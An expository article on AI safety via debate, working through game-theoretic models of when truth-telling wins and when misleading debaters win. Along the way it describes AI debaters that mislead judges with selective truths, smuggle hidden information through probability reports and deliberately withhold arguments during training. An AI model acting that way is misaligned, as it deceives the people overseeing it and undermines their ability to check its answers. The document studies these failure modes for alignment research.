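# Formal debate games in which truth-telling is not the winning strategy

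## What a debate game is and what it means for the truth to win

AI debate is a method for getting trustworthy answers from AI systems whose work a person cannot check unaided. Two systems argue for their answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do, and the system the judge picks as the winner earns a reward. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a way to train AI. The name also covers an unrelated technique in which several models discuss a problem in turn and take a majority vote, with no judge to persuade. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two.

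Much of AI training relies on human approval. A person who couldn't program a backflip can still watch a simulated robot attempt one and judge whether it looks right. This stops working when the answer is too complicated for the person to judge, such as a thousand-page proof in unfamiliar mathematics. In debate, a second, equally capable system looks for flaws in the first system's answer, and the person judges their arguments.

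In the 2018 game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and each debater plays to maximise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

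This exchange covers only some of what is relevant to Alaska and Bali. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies, and a debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, yet one game between two strong players is decent evidence about who had the better position. The inference works only if both sides pick their best moves and the judge can evaluate the final position.

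Whether the truth wins depends on what "AI safety via debate" calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper states that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does hold, the hope is that in every equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only their own) both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The rules do not force either debater to lie. Unlike courtroom lawyers, who are given a side to defend, the debaters choose their answers and can both choose the true one.

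Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem about debates in which the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice wins under perfect play if, whatever Bob says at each turn, she can reply in a way that leads the program to say yes in the end. With polynomially many turns, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. As far as anyone knows, a judge working alone could settle far less. But the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power and lets the designer pick the judge to suit the problem. A human judge can't be programmed to suit the problem, and Irving and colleagues themselves call the result an analogy.

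### Zero-sum games, on one small example

Suppose a question has three possible answers: one true, one false but persuasive, and one false and unpersuasive. Two debaters each pick an answer without seeing the other's choice, then argue, and the judge divides the reward between them. The numbers below are the row debater's rewards.

| | True | Slick | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
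| **Slick** | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Clumsy** | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

The column debater receives the negative of that number, so the game is *zero-sum*, meaning one side gains what the other loses. If both debaters answer True, each gets 0, and a debater who switches alone drops to −0.5. So True against True is an equilibrium, the only one in this table.

Even so, True is not always the best answer. Against an opponent who gives the clumsy answer, the slick answer scores 1 and the true answer only 0.5. True is therefore not a *dominant strategy*, meaning one that does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does. It would be dominant if its payoff against Clumsy were 1 instead of 0.5.

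*Minimax* reasoning instead ranks strategies by their worst possible payoff. The worst payoff is 0 for True, −0.5 for Slick and −1 for Clumsy, so the best a debater can guarantee is 0. By answering True, the opponent can hold the row debater to 0. When the most that one player can guarantee equals the least that the opponent can hold them to, that payoff is the *value* of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two are always equal in finite two-player zero-sum games, provided the players may randomise. It follows, as lecture slides by Nisarg Shah explain, that the equilibria are exactly the pairings of one player's best-guarantee strategy with the other's. Each debater therefore gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, even if one equilibrium is honest and another is dishonest.

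### Kovařík and Carey's general model

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the proposal into a mathematical model in which one can ask, of a particular set of rules, whether the truth wins under them. They separate what the designer of a debate has to accept from what the designer can choose. The part to accept is the *debate environment*:

- a set of possible worlds, with a prior distribution π that gives the chance of each world w;
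- a set of questions q and a set of answers a;
- a function τ(q, a, w), never negative, for how far an answer lies from the truth in world w;
- a set of experiments, each of which tells the judge that the actual world belongs to some smaller set of worlds.

For example, the question might be which restaurant to visit tonight. The worlds differ in what the diner likes, among other things. The distance τ is how dissatisfied the diner would be at restaurant a. An experiment might be comparing two menus. For questions with clear right and wrong answers, τ can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

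The designer chooses the question and the legal answers, the language of the arguments, which arguments a debater may make at each point, when the debate stops, how the dialogue determines the judge's experiment, and the payoffs. A program can enforce some of these choices. For example, it can block a repeated sentence, but only a judge can spot the same point made in different words.

1. Chance draws a world w from π. Both debaters see it, along with the question.
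2. In the *answering phase* the debaters simultaneously pick answers a₁ and a₂.
3. In the *argumentation phase* they alternate permitted arguments until the termination condition holds.
4. The judge performs a single experiment, which depends on the dialogue so far, and learns the result.
5. The dialogue and the result together fix a payoff u₁ between −1 and 1 for debater 1. Debater 2 gets −u₁.
6. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome, with a random choice in case of a tie.

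The *debate error* is the distance τ between that outcome and the truth.

Kovařík and Carey treat the judge as part of the rules rather than as a player, so a less patient judge is represented by a different termination condition and a more gullible one by a different payoff function. They also assume that the debaters have perfect knowledge of the world, which is a strong assumption when the question is about someone's taste in restaurants. They list imperfectly informed debaters among the extensions, along with debaters who answer one after the other and a judge who asks questions.

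Most of a debate game can be simplified, even though it has two phases and an open-ended exchange of arguments. Once the question, the world and both answers are fixed, the argumentation phase is a zero-sum game in which each side sees every move. The standard tool for such games is *backward induction*. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe it as finding the best final moves first, taking those as given, and working back towards the start.

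For example, in a debate between True and Slick, each debater makes one argument, and all payoffs are counted for True. If True speaks first, it has two possible openings. Slick's replies to the first would leave True with 0.9 or 0.2, and its replies to the second would leave True with 0.6 or 0.4. Slick will choose the reply that is worse for True, so the openings are worth 0.2 and 0.4, and True chooses the second. If Slick speaks first, one opening allows True replies worth 0.6 or 0.1, and the other allows replies worth 0.8 or 0.3. True would choose the reply worth 0.6 or 0.8, so Slick chooses the first opening and True gets 0.6. If a coin toss decides who speaks first, the pairing is worth 0.5 on average, which is the entry in the table above.

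Doing this for every pair of answers reduces the argumentation phase to a payoff table, one for each question and world. Debaters who expect optimal arguing can then ignore the arguments and just choose a row or a column. If the speaking order is random and the rules treat both debaters alike, the table is also symmetric, meaning that swapping the two answers flips the sign of the payoff. Such a game has value 0 whatever numbers are in the table. Two debaters who both settle on the slick falsehood therefore earn an average reward of 0, the same as two who both tell the truth, so nobody can use the average reward to tell which they did.

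Hence the need for a separate yardstick. Kovařík and Carey call a debate *ε-truth-promoting* in a world w if, for every equilibrium and every complete dialogue t that can arise from playing it, the outcome o(w, t) satisfies

τ(q, o(w, t), w) ≤ ε.

If that holds in every world with positive prior probability, the debate is ε-truth-promoting in the worst case, or simply *truth-promoting* when ε = 0. Truth promotion in expectation is weaker. It also has to hold for every equilibrium, but it requires only that the error, averaged over worlds and dialogues, stay within ε.

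The two versions can give very different results. Suppose the table above describes 95 worlds in 100, and in the other five the slick answer beats the true one by 0.2. The debaters know which world they are in, so they tell the truth in the 95, but in the other five Slick is a dominant strategy and both use it. If any false answer counts as an error of 1, the expected error is 0.05 and the worst-case error is 1, the maximum. Which figure matters depends on what the answers are for and whether someone can steer the questions towards those five worlds.

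Both versions depend only on the final answer, so a debate that teaches an ignorant judge nothing can score as badly as one that persuades a well-informed judge to reject the truth.

### Four claims that sound alike

People who say that the truth wins in some form of debate may mean any of four things.

In the most demanding sense, the truth wins when honesty is a dominant strategy. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, prove this for a protocol in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. If the claim is true, an honest Alice wins no matter what Bob does, and if it is false, an honest Bob wins with overwhelming probability no matter what Alice does. The guarantee covers each individual question. Neither debater has to guess what the other will do, and Li and colleagues argue that this makes training more stable. Dominance alone doesn't guarantee that honesty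 does better than lying. If the table's entries for True were 0 against Slick and 1 against Clumsy, the True and Slick rows would be identical, so both strategies would be dominant and honesty would have no advantage over the slick lie. Li and colleagues' result is stronger than dominance alone because the dishonest side loses to an honest opponent.

A much weaker claim is that honesty is *one* equilibrium. If we change only the True against Slick entry in the original table, from 0.5 to 0, two honest debaters still have no reason to switch, but neither do two slick ones, and both pairs earn the same. So a proof that an honest equilibrium exists gives no reason to expect training to reach it.

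Irving and colleagues hoped that every equilibrium would be honest, and Kovařík and Carey's definition requires this, with an allowance of ε. The original table meets this requirement even though honesty is not dominant there. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar goal, under which a protocol succeeds if, in every equilibrium, the answering debater is right on almost all questions. Its theorem uses a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing a reply. If the problems split into sub-claims in a suitably stable way and the debaters can answer those sub-claims, then in every approximate equilibrium of this kind the leader answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where this ε depends on how well these assumptions hold.

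Shah's slides point out that it makes no difference who commits first in an ordinary zero-sum game, but this requires players who randomise freely over fixed sets of strategies. The Stackelberg condition can therefore matter in the work of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who have the leader commit to one strategy from a limited set and build the follower's reply out of repeated calls to that strategy. Li and colleagues object to this dependence on the leader's strategy, since a winning reply that depends on the opponent's particular way of cheating is harder to learn than one that works against everybody.

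The last claim is that the judge is usually right, given particular debaters and a particular mix of questions. Experiments measure how often the judge is right, beginning with the 2018 paper's trial on images of digits. The claim can hold for a game whose equilibria are all dishonest, if the debaters have not yet found the dishonest answer that wins, and it can fail for a truth-promoting game if the honest debater argues badly. A good score with today's debaters is therefore weak evidence about stronger ones unless we also know something about the equilibria.

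Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline an argument that an AI research agent trained by debate is safe to use inside a company. The argument needs evidence that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, a proof that errors stay below a set fraction in any such equilibrium, and a setting where that fraction of errors can't do great harm. The equilibrium concerns policies, meaning how a system behaves across all debates, so a system can blunder in some debates and still be in approximate equilibrium. They say the evidence about training is a major gap, because a system might deliberately avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training does not reinforce them. Irving and colleagues had already described another way training could fail to reach equilibrium. Both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because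 there are none left to expose, then one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

All four claims also take the payoffs as given, and a very small change to the payoffs can reverse the result. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a debate among any number of AI agents. The agents take turns naming one of two answers, each seeing the earlier choices, and then argue before a judge who ignores that they select their evidence. Each agent wants the judge to pick its answer, but also slightly prefers the judge to be wrong. Evidence for the truth is slightly stronger than evidence for the falsehood. All the agents tell the truth if their number is even, and all of them lie if it is odd.

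The reason is that the truth's small edge only breaks ties. When two agents disagree, they produce equal amounts of evidence, so the edge decides the debate and the agent who gives the false answer loses. With three agents, one side always has a majority, so the edge never matters. If the first two disagree, the third can make either answer win, and it picks the false one because it slightly prefers a wrong verdict. The first two foresee this and give the false answer too. All three then agree, so there is no debate and the judge has to accept their answer.

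### Lying, and misleading with the truth

So far "honest" has meant "gives the true answer", which is how Buhl and colleagues define it. Ordinary usage is different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker does not believe, made with the intention that someone else shall believe it. On that definition, a debater who believes a wrong answer is not lying, yet still produces a debate error. Such a debater cannot occur in Kovařík and Carey's basic model, because both sides see the true world, so whoever gives a wrong answer knows it is wrong.

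A debater can defend a wrong answer without saying anything false. Suppose that Alice, in the vacation debate, had said only that the ordinary passport service takes eight weeks. Even if this were true, the judge would wrongly rule out Bali, because Alice didn't mention the expedited service.

A debate can still go wrong when its verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater with a winning case can usually win in many ways, and can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They study a protocol in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities. Small deviations in those reports do not affect who wins, so a debater can use them to convey information about something the judge never asked about. Even if each round reveals very little, the total can grow in proportion to the number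 of rounds. Buhl and colleagues similarly concede in a footnote that debating whether a research paper contains untrue claims might not catch claims that are true but subtly misleading.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is about lies, and it is more plausible for lies than for selective truths. If a debater makes a false statement about a checkable fact, the opponent can point to it, and the judge can check it and penalize the liar. Kovařík and Carey find this convincing enough to leave false reports out of *feature debate*, their simplest special case, in which each argument reveals the true value of one elementary feature of the world. A misleading truth passes any such check. The opponent can only supply the missing facts, which takes turns, and the judge will hear only a limited number of them.

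## Debates that reveal one feature at a time

Kovařík and Carey took the idea of feature debate from an experiment on handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues showed two programs a digit and hid it from the judge, a small neural network. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The dishonest program couldn't misreport a pixel, but it could pick pixels that would fool the judge.

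Irving and colleagues had trained the judge on pixels picked at random. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the six pixels came from a debate in which the dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest program 88.9% of the time. The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules let the debaters reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest program couldn't disprove an 8 by showing black where an 8 has a stroke. Irving and colleagues suspect that this restriction is why those lies worked.

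### The rules of feature debate

Kovařík and Carey replace the pixels with features of any kind:

- A world w is an endless list of features w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. The prior π says how likely the various lists are.
- A question asks for the value f(w) of some function f of the features, also between 0 and 1.
- An answer a is any number between 0 and 1, and its error is |f(w) − a|.
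- Each of the judge's possible experiments reveals the value of one feature.

Many questions fit this form. The value of f is 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no question and can fall in between for a question about probability. A measurement such as the distance to the Moon can be rescaled to fit. If the answer has several numbers, the designer can hold a separate debate about each.

After the debaters have picked answers a₁ and a₂, a random draw decides who speaks first. They then alternate until each has revealed N features. Neither may reveal a feature that is already out. The judge then forms a belief, written f̂, which is the expected value of f under π given the revealed features, and debater 1 receives

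u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|.

Debater 2 receives the negative of Debater 1's payoff. A debater therefore does well when the judge's final belief is close to their own answer and far from the opponent's. The true value f(w) doesn't appear in the payoff, so a true answer helps a debater only if the revealed features bring the judge's belief near it.

A hall light with a switch at each end is a small example. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, so its state is the *exclusive-or* of two features, each equal to 1 if its switch is up and 0 if it is down. The judge can't see the light or the switches, but knows that each switch is independently up with probability 0.1. The world also contains irrelevant features, such as the colour of the carpet. An answer of 1 means "on", 0 means "off", and 0.3 means roughly "probably off".

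### Why nobody lies, and what the judge overlooks

Kovařík and Carey assume that every report is true, because the opponent would expose a lie. The judge can check only one feature per debate, but that is enough to catch a liar, who can then receive −1, the lowest payoff in the game. The same check would expose a debater who made a false accusation. Arguing therefore amounts to choosing which feature to reveal.

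Irving and colleagues describe the same deterrent in a game about a photograph of a cat or a dog, where each debater may reveal only one pixel per debate. Suppose Alice says a certain pixel is green. If Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing the pixel, so he concedes that she is right if he doesn't reveal it. The deterrent works only for things somebody can eventually inspect. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever uncovers the coin.

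The judge in feature debate calculates probabilities correctly but is a *naive judge*, one who ignores that a debater chose what to reveal. A naive judge who hears that the north switch is up updates as if this fact had been revealed by chance, without considering why the debater revealed the north switch and not the south one. Sornwanee, whose judge makes the same mistake, calls it selection neglect.

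Selection neglect can mislead judges even when both sides get equal space. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a population in which a fifth of the observations equal 9 and the rest equal 4, so the average is 5. If one advocate shows 9s and the other shows the same number of 4s, a reader who averages them gets 6.5. Real people are probably less naive. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), people trusted selected evidence too much, but they trusted it less when the sender had more evidence to select from. Cao and Sun read such results as showing that people are not sceptical enough, whereas their model assumes that people are not sceptical at all. Judges who do allow for selection need a different analysis, because they can also learn from what a debater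 leaves out.

### Which answers win

Suppose the debaters have given different answers. The one with the higher answer wants the judge's belief to end up high, and the other wants it low. Call them the high side and the low side. If both argue as well as possible, the final belief depends only on who opens:

- L is the final belief when the high side opens, so that the low side makes the last argument.
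- H is the final belief when the low side opens, so that the high side makes the last argument.

Backward induction gives both numbers. In symbols, with i₁ to i₂ₙ standing for the features revealed in turn,

L = max over i₁, min over i₂, …, max over i₂ₙ₋₁, min over i₂ₙ of f̂,

H = min over i₁, max over i₂, …, min over i₂ₙ₋₁, max over i₂ₙ of f̂.

L is never larger than H, so speaking second never hurts. Suppose first that each side makes one argument. Let x be the high side's best opening and y the low side's. If x and y are different features, let B be the judge's belief after both are revealed. When the high side opens with x, the low side could reply with y, so L is at most B. When the low side opens with y, the high side could reply with x, so H is at least B. If x and y are the same feature, both games start with that feature revealed, and the last speaker pushes the belief down in one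 game and up in the other. This reasoning assumes that the judge's belief depends only on which features are revealed, not on who revealed them. Applying it repeatedly extends the result to longer debates.

Kovařík and Carey prove in Lemma 8 that an answer is optimal exactly when it lies between L and H, inclusive.

Let a₁ be the higher answer, and consider how debater 1's payoff changes as the judge's belief b rises from 0 to 1. Up to a₂ the payoff is constant at −(a₁ − a₂). It then climbs until b reaches a₁, and stays at a₁ − a₂ from there on. Since it never falls, pushing the belief up is always a best way for debater 1 to argue, and pushing it down is always a best way for debater 2. The belief therefore ends at L if debater 1 opens and at H if debater 2 opens. Each happens half the time, so debater 1 expects

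½(|L − a₂| − |L − a₁|) + ½(|H − a₂| − |H − a₁|).

Each answer a enters this expression through |L − a| + |H − a|, the sum of its distances to the two ends of the interval. For an answer inside the interval, that sum is H − L, wherever inside it lies. For an answer outside, the sum is H − L plus twice the distance to the nearer end. The H − L terms cancel, which leaves

expected u₁ = dist(a₂, [L, H]) − dist(a₁, [L, H]),

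where dist is the distance from an answer to the interval, and is 0 for answers inside it. If a₁ is the lower answer, the two speaking orders trade places and the average is the same. If the answers are equal, both sides of the formula are 0.

The appendix to Kovařík and Carey's paper gives half this amount. The error comes from an intermediate formula for the second speaker's payoff, which is reliable only when that speaker's answer lies inside the interval. The error doesn't affect the lemma, because halving every payoff doesn't change which answers are best.

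Debater 1 can influence only the term dist(a₁, [L, H]), and the best they can do is make it 0. This is true whatever debater 2 answers, so every answer in the interval is a dominant strategy and no answer outside it is ever optimal. In every equilibrium, both debaters answer from inside the interval. The worst debate error that optimal play can produce in world w is therefore the distance from f(w) to the farther end:

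max(|L − f(w)|, |H − f(w)|).

A debate is truth-promoting only if L and H both equal the truth in every world that can occur. If the truth merely lies somewhere between them, a debater earns just as much with any other answer in the interval.

The interval also depends on how the payoff measures distance. Kovařík and Carey remark that other payoff functions might give different results, and squared distances are an easy example. With u₁ = (f̂ − a₂)² − (f̂ − a₁)², the high side still pushes the belief up and the low side pushes it down, but the average payoff over the two speaking orders is now (m − a₂)² − (m − a₁)², where m is the midpoint of L and H. The only optimal answer is then m, instead of many equally good ones, but m has no special connection with the truth.

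### The hall light, worked through

Suppose both switches are up. The light is off, so the true answer is 0. Each debater makes one argument. The judge's final belief depends on how many switches the debaters have revealed.

| Revealed | Judge's belief that the light is on |
|---|---|
| Neither switch | 0.18 |
| One switch (up) | 0.9 |
| Both switches (up) | 0 |

Before either switch is revealed, the chance that exactly one is up is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Once the judge knows that one switch is up, the light is on if the other is down, which has probability 0.9. Once both switches are revealed, the judge knows that the light is off.

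When the high side opens, it talks about the carpet, which is irrelevant. If it revealed a switch instead, the low side would reveal the other one and the belief would drop to 0. The low side then wants to show that both switches are up, but it has only one argument, and revealing just one switch would raise the belief to 0.9. So it also mentions something irrelevant, and the belief stays at 0.18, which gives L = 0.18.

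If the low side opens, H = 0.9 whatever it reveals. If it reveals a switch, the high side changes the subject, so the judge learns about only that switch. If it talks about the carpet, the high side reveals a switch itself.

The optimal answers run from 0.18 to 0.9. The truth lies 0.18 below this interval, so a truthful debater loses 0.18 on average to any opponent whose answer is inside it. The table gives the truthful debater's payoff against three such opponents.

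| Opponent's answer | Truthful debater opens | Truthful debater speaks last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.14 | −0.18 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.54 | −0.18 |

Against an opponent who answers 0.5 or 0.9, the truthful debater wins when speaking last but loses by more when speaking first. The gap between the two columns is the *last-mover advantage*, the gain from making an argument that nobody can answer. Two truthful debaters would each get 0, but either could gain 0.18 by switching to an answer such as 0.5. The only equilibria therefore have false answers, even though neither debater has misreported a feature and the judge has done the arithmetic correctly.

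Both switches are up in only one world in a hundred, and the same debate is much more accurate in the other 99. In 81 of them both switches are down. The low side reveals one switch, which brings the belief to 0.1. The high side can't raise it again, because revealing the other switch would bring it to 0. If the high side opens, its best move is to mention something irrelevant, and the low side's reply again brings the belief to 0.1. L and H are therefore both 0.1, and the only optimal answer is 0.1 away from the truth. In the remaining 18 worlds exactly one switch is up. The high side reveals it, which brings the belief to 0.9. The low side can't lower it, because revealing the switch that is down would prove that the light is on. L and H are therefore both 0.9, which is again 0.1 away from the truth.

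The debate reduces the judge's error on average. Averaged over all the worlds, the error is at most 0.108, even if the debaters always settle on the worst answer in the interval, compared with 0.18 for a judge who hears no arguments and always answers "off". But in the one bad world, the debate can end with an answer of 0.9, even though the judge's starting belief was only 0.18 from the truth.

The bad world is rare only if the judge's prior is right. If each switch is really up nine times in ten and the judge still believes one in ten, both are up in 81 worlds in a hundred, and the false equilibria become the normal case. Kovařík and Carey warn in general terms that a biased judge could make such worst cases the norm.

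### Enough rounds to reveal everything relevant

The truthful debater lost because one argument could not reveal two switches. If each debater has two arguments, the truthful one can reveal both switches whatever the opponent does, and the judge concludes that the light is off. More generally, a feature debate with N rounds is truth-promoting for every question whose answer depends on at most N features (Kovařík and Carey, Proposition 9).

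To prove this, suppose f depends on at most N features. Each debater has N arguments, so either can reveal all the relevant features alone. If the opponent reveals one of them, the debater needs one fewer turn. Once all of them are revealed, the judge's belief equals f(w), and revealing irrelevant features can't change it.

The high side can thus guarantee a final belief of at least f(w), and the low side can guarantee one of at most f(w), regardless of who opens. L and H must therefore both equal f(w), so the interval contains only the true answer, which by Lemma 8 is the only optimal one.

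When L and H both equal f(w), the payoff formula gives debater 1 an expected payoff of |a₂ − f(w)| − |a₁ − f(w)|. Moving an answer away from the truth therefore lowers a debater's expected payoff by exactly the distance moved, whatever the opponent says. In the hall with two arguments each, an answer of 0.5 loses 0.5 to the truthful answer in either speaking order. Honesty is then the only dominant strategy, which is a stronger result than the definition of truth promotion requires, and it holds even if the judge is just as naive.

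The proposition does rely heavily on the judge in another way, because once all the relevant features are out, the judge has to work out f from them alone. This is easy for two light switches, but for a thousand-page proof the judge would have to read every relevant line and check how the lines fit together, which is the work that debate was supposed to spare the judge. Under Proposition 9, the debaters help by finding the few relevant features among endless irrelevant ones. That can be valuable, but it is much less help than in the 2018 theorem, where a judge who follows one line of argument gets an answer that depends on a huge tree of them. Debaters in feature debate also can't make a high-level claim such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear" and leave the opponent to dispute it. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to the success of debate, and list them among the extensions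 their model needs.

The number of rounds can also be prohibitive. A question that depends on 500 features needs 500 rounds, or 1,000 arguments, before the proposition guarantees anything. If the debate stops even one round short of the number of relevant features, the error can be as large as 1, as Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 10 shows. But honesty can win without that many rounds. In the digit experiment, each program revealed just three pixels, far too few to determine the whole image, and the honest one still won almost nine times in ten.

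## Questions on which the misleading side wins

When a debate ends before all the relevant features have been revealed, how much this hurts the judge's accuracy depends on the question. Suppose five coins lie under five cups. Both debaters can see all the coins, but the judge knows only that each landed heads independently with probability 1/2. In each argument, a debater either lifts one cup or reveals something irrelevant, such as the colour of the table. Each debater has three arguments, so neither can reveal all five coins without the other's help.

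### Claims that need every part to be true

Suppose the question is whether all five coins show heads, and they do. The true answer is 1, and the judge starts with a belief of 1/32. The high side, which is honest here, lifts a cup, and the belief rises to 1/16. The low side talks about the table, which leaves the belief unchanged. The high side lifts two more cups, one per turn, while the low side keeps talking about the table, and the debate ends with a belief of 1/4.

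Neither side could have done better. The high side can always show three heads, which keeps the final belief at 1/4 or above, and the low side can always avoid mentioning the coins, which keeps it at 1/4 or below. This holds whoever speaks first, so L and H are both 1/4, and 1/4 is the only optimal answer. A truthful debater loses by 3/4 to an opponent who answers 1/4, and by 1/2 to one who answers 0, even though 0 is as wrong as an answer can be.

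The same reasoning covers any *conjunction*, a claim that is true only if all K features equal 1. If the features are fair coins and K = N + m, the honest debater can reveal only N of them, so the judge's belief in a true claim rises only to 2⁻ᵐ. Each extra round doubles that belief. A debate that ends ten rounds before every feature is revealed leaves it below 0.001.

Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a much longer argument than the other. If any coin shows tails, the low side lifts that cup and the belief drops to 0 for good. The debate gets the exact truth in 31 of the 32 possible arrangements and is off by 3/4 in the other, so its average error is 3/4 × 1/32, or about 0.023. In that last arrangement, the low side can see every coin but never shows one with tails, which is a good clue to the truth that a naive judge ignores.

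Restricting the debaters to "yes" and "no" makes the result for that one arrangement worse. A final belief of 1/4 is closer to "no", so "no" beats "yes" by 1/2, and both debaters say "no" even though they can see five heads. The debate error is then 1. The restriction also hides the truth from someone who understands the game. With fractional answers, that person could have inferred five heads from the answer 1/4, since the debaters would have answered 0 if any coin showed tails.

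Treating each part of a claim as a fair coin flip exaggerates the problem when the parts are usually true. Suppose a proof has 500 steps, all correct, and the judge gives each step a 0.999 chance of being correct. If each debater can show 100 steps, the honest one raises the judge's belief in the proof from 0.61 to 0.67. That is a small gain for 100 arguments, but "correct" would win a yes-or-no debate. If the judge gives each step a 0.99 chance instead, the belief rises only from 0.007 to 0.018, and the honest debater loses badly. The result depends heavily on how much the judge trusts the steps that neither debater has shown.

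Conjunctions are also a problem for much richer kinds of debate. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and Bob picks one to contest, without needing to know which are false. If she says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, when most do not, a random pick from the papers she cites catches a false sub-claim at least a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single bad paper could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. A conjunction of n sub-claims is just as fragile, since one false sub-claim makes it false. Li and colleagues' protocol makes Alice lose if her argument is too fragile in this sense. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can use substantially fewer checks.

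### Whether the number of heads is odd

Another question about the same five coins is whether the number of heads is odd. The answer is the exclusive-or of five features, whereas the state of the hall light was the exclusive-or of two.

The judge starts with a belief of 1/2. The honest debater lifts a cup and shows heads. The total is now odd if the other four coins have an even number of heads, which has probability 1/2, so the belief doesn't change. Lifting the second and third cups doesn't change it either, because the total is equally likely to be odd or even as long as at least one coin is hidden. The opponent doesn't talk about the coins, and the debate ends with two cups still down and the belief still at 1/2.

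| Arguments made by the honest debater | Belief that all five are heads | Belief that the number of heads is odd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4, if the rules allowed it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5, if the rules allowed it | 1 | 0 or 1, whichever is true |

Together the debaters have six arguments, enough to lift all five cups, but one of them always prefers that the judge not learn whether the number is odd or even. The low side won't help if it is odd, and the high side won't help if it is even. L and H are therefore both 1/2 in every arrangement of the coins, and the only optimal answer is 1/2. A truthful debater loses 1/2 to an opponent who gives that answer.

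The error is the same in all 32 arrangements, so it doesn't average out as it does with the conjunction. Adding a round helps only if it lets a debater lift the last cup. Sign errors in a long calculation work the same way. If a result is the product of many numbers, each as likely to be negative as positive, a judge who knows all but one of the signs still has no information about the sign of the result.

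The judge's belief stays the same only because the coins are fair. In the hall light example, each switch was probably down, so every revealed switch swung the judge's belief.

### Proposition 10 and its proof

Kovařík and Carey use these two types of question to show that Proposition 9 does not hold with fewer rounds. By Proposition 10, if a debate has N rounds and the question depends on N + 1 features, the debate error can be 1 in the worst world and 1/2 in expectation.

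The proof of the worst case uses a conjunction, but fair coins aren't enough. A debate that stops one round short has m = 1, so the final belief and the error would both be 1/2. Kovařík and Carey's appendix therefore uses features drawn uniformly from the interval [0, 1]. The answer is 1 if the first N + 1 features all equal exactly 1, and 0 otherwise, and the true world is the one where every feature equals 1.

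- A hidden feature has probability 0 of being exactly 1, so the judge's belief is 0 until all N + 1 relevant features are out.
- The high side can reveal only N of them, and the low side can spend all its turns on irrelevant features.
- The final belief is therefore 0 in both speaking orders, which makes L and H both 0.
- By Lemma 8, the only optimal answer is 0. The truth is 1, so the error is 1.

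This world has probability zero, as does every other single world under this prior. It still counts because Kovařík and Carey take the worst case over the *support* of the prior, which contains every world whose neighborhoods, however small, all have positive probability. An example with biased coins may seem less artificial. If each coin shows heads with probability 0.01, a debate that stops one round short of proving "all heads" leaves the belief at 0.01, for an error of 0.99. However, a larger error requires a rarer world. With three rounds and four coins, the probability that all four show heads is one in a hundred million.

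The expected error is 1/2 when the first N + 1 features are fair coins and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Either debater can keep the belief at 1/2 by revealing none of the coins, because the other can't reveal all N + 1 alone. L and H are therefore both 1/2 in every world, so the only optimal answer is 1/2. The truth is always 0 or 1, so the error is 1/2 in every world.

The two halves of the proposition need different questions. The conjunction used for the worst case has an expected error of 0, because the bad world has probability zero, and the question about odd and even has an error of at most 1/2 in every world.

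Kovařík and Carey show that the same problem arises with smoother questions, where a tiny change in one feature doesn't flip the answer. For example, the conjunction can be replaced with the product of the N + 1 features, each raised to the 99th power. When all the features equal 1, the product is 1, but the judge expects the last hidden feature to contribute a factor of only 1/100 on average. The judge's belief therefore ends at 0.01, an error of 0.99. Higher powers bring the error arbitrarily close to 1.

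### Stalling with true objections

In both examples so far, the misleading debater could win by changing the subject. They can also use up an honest opponent's turns by raising true facts that look damaging and take time to explain.

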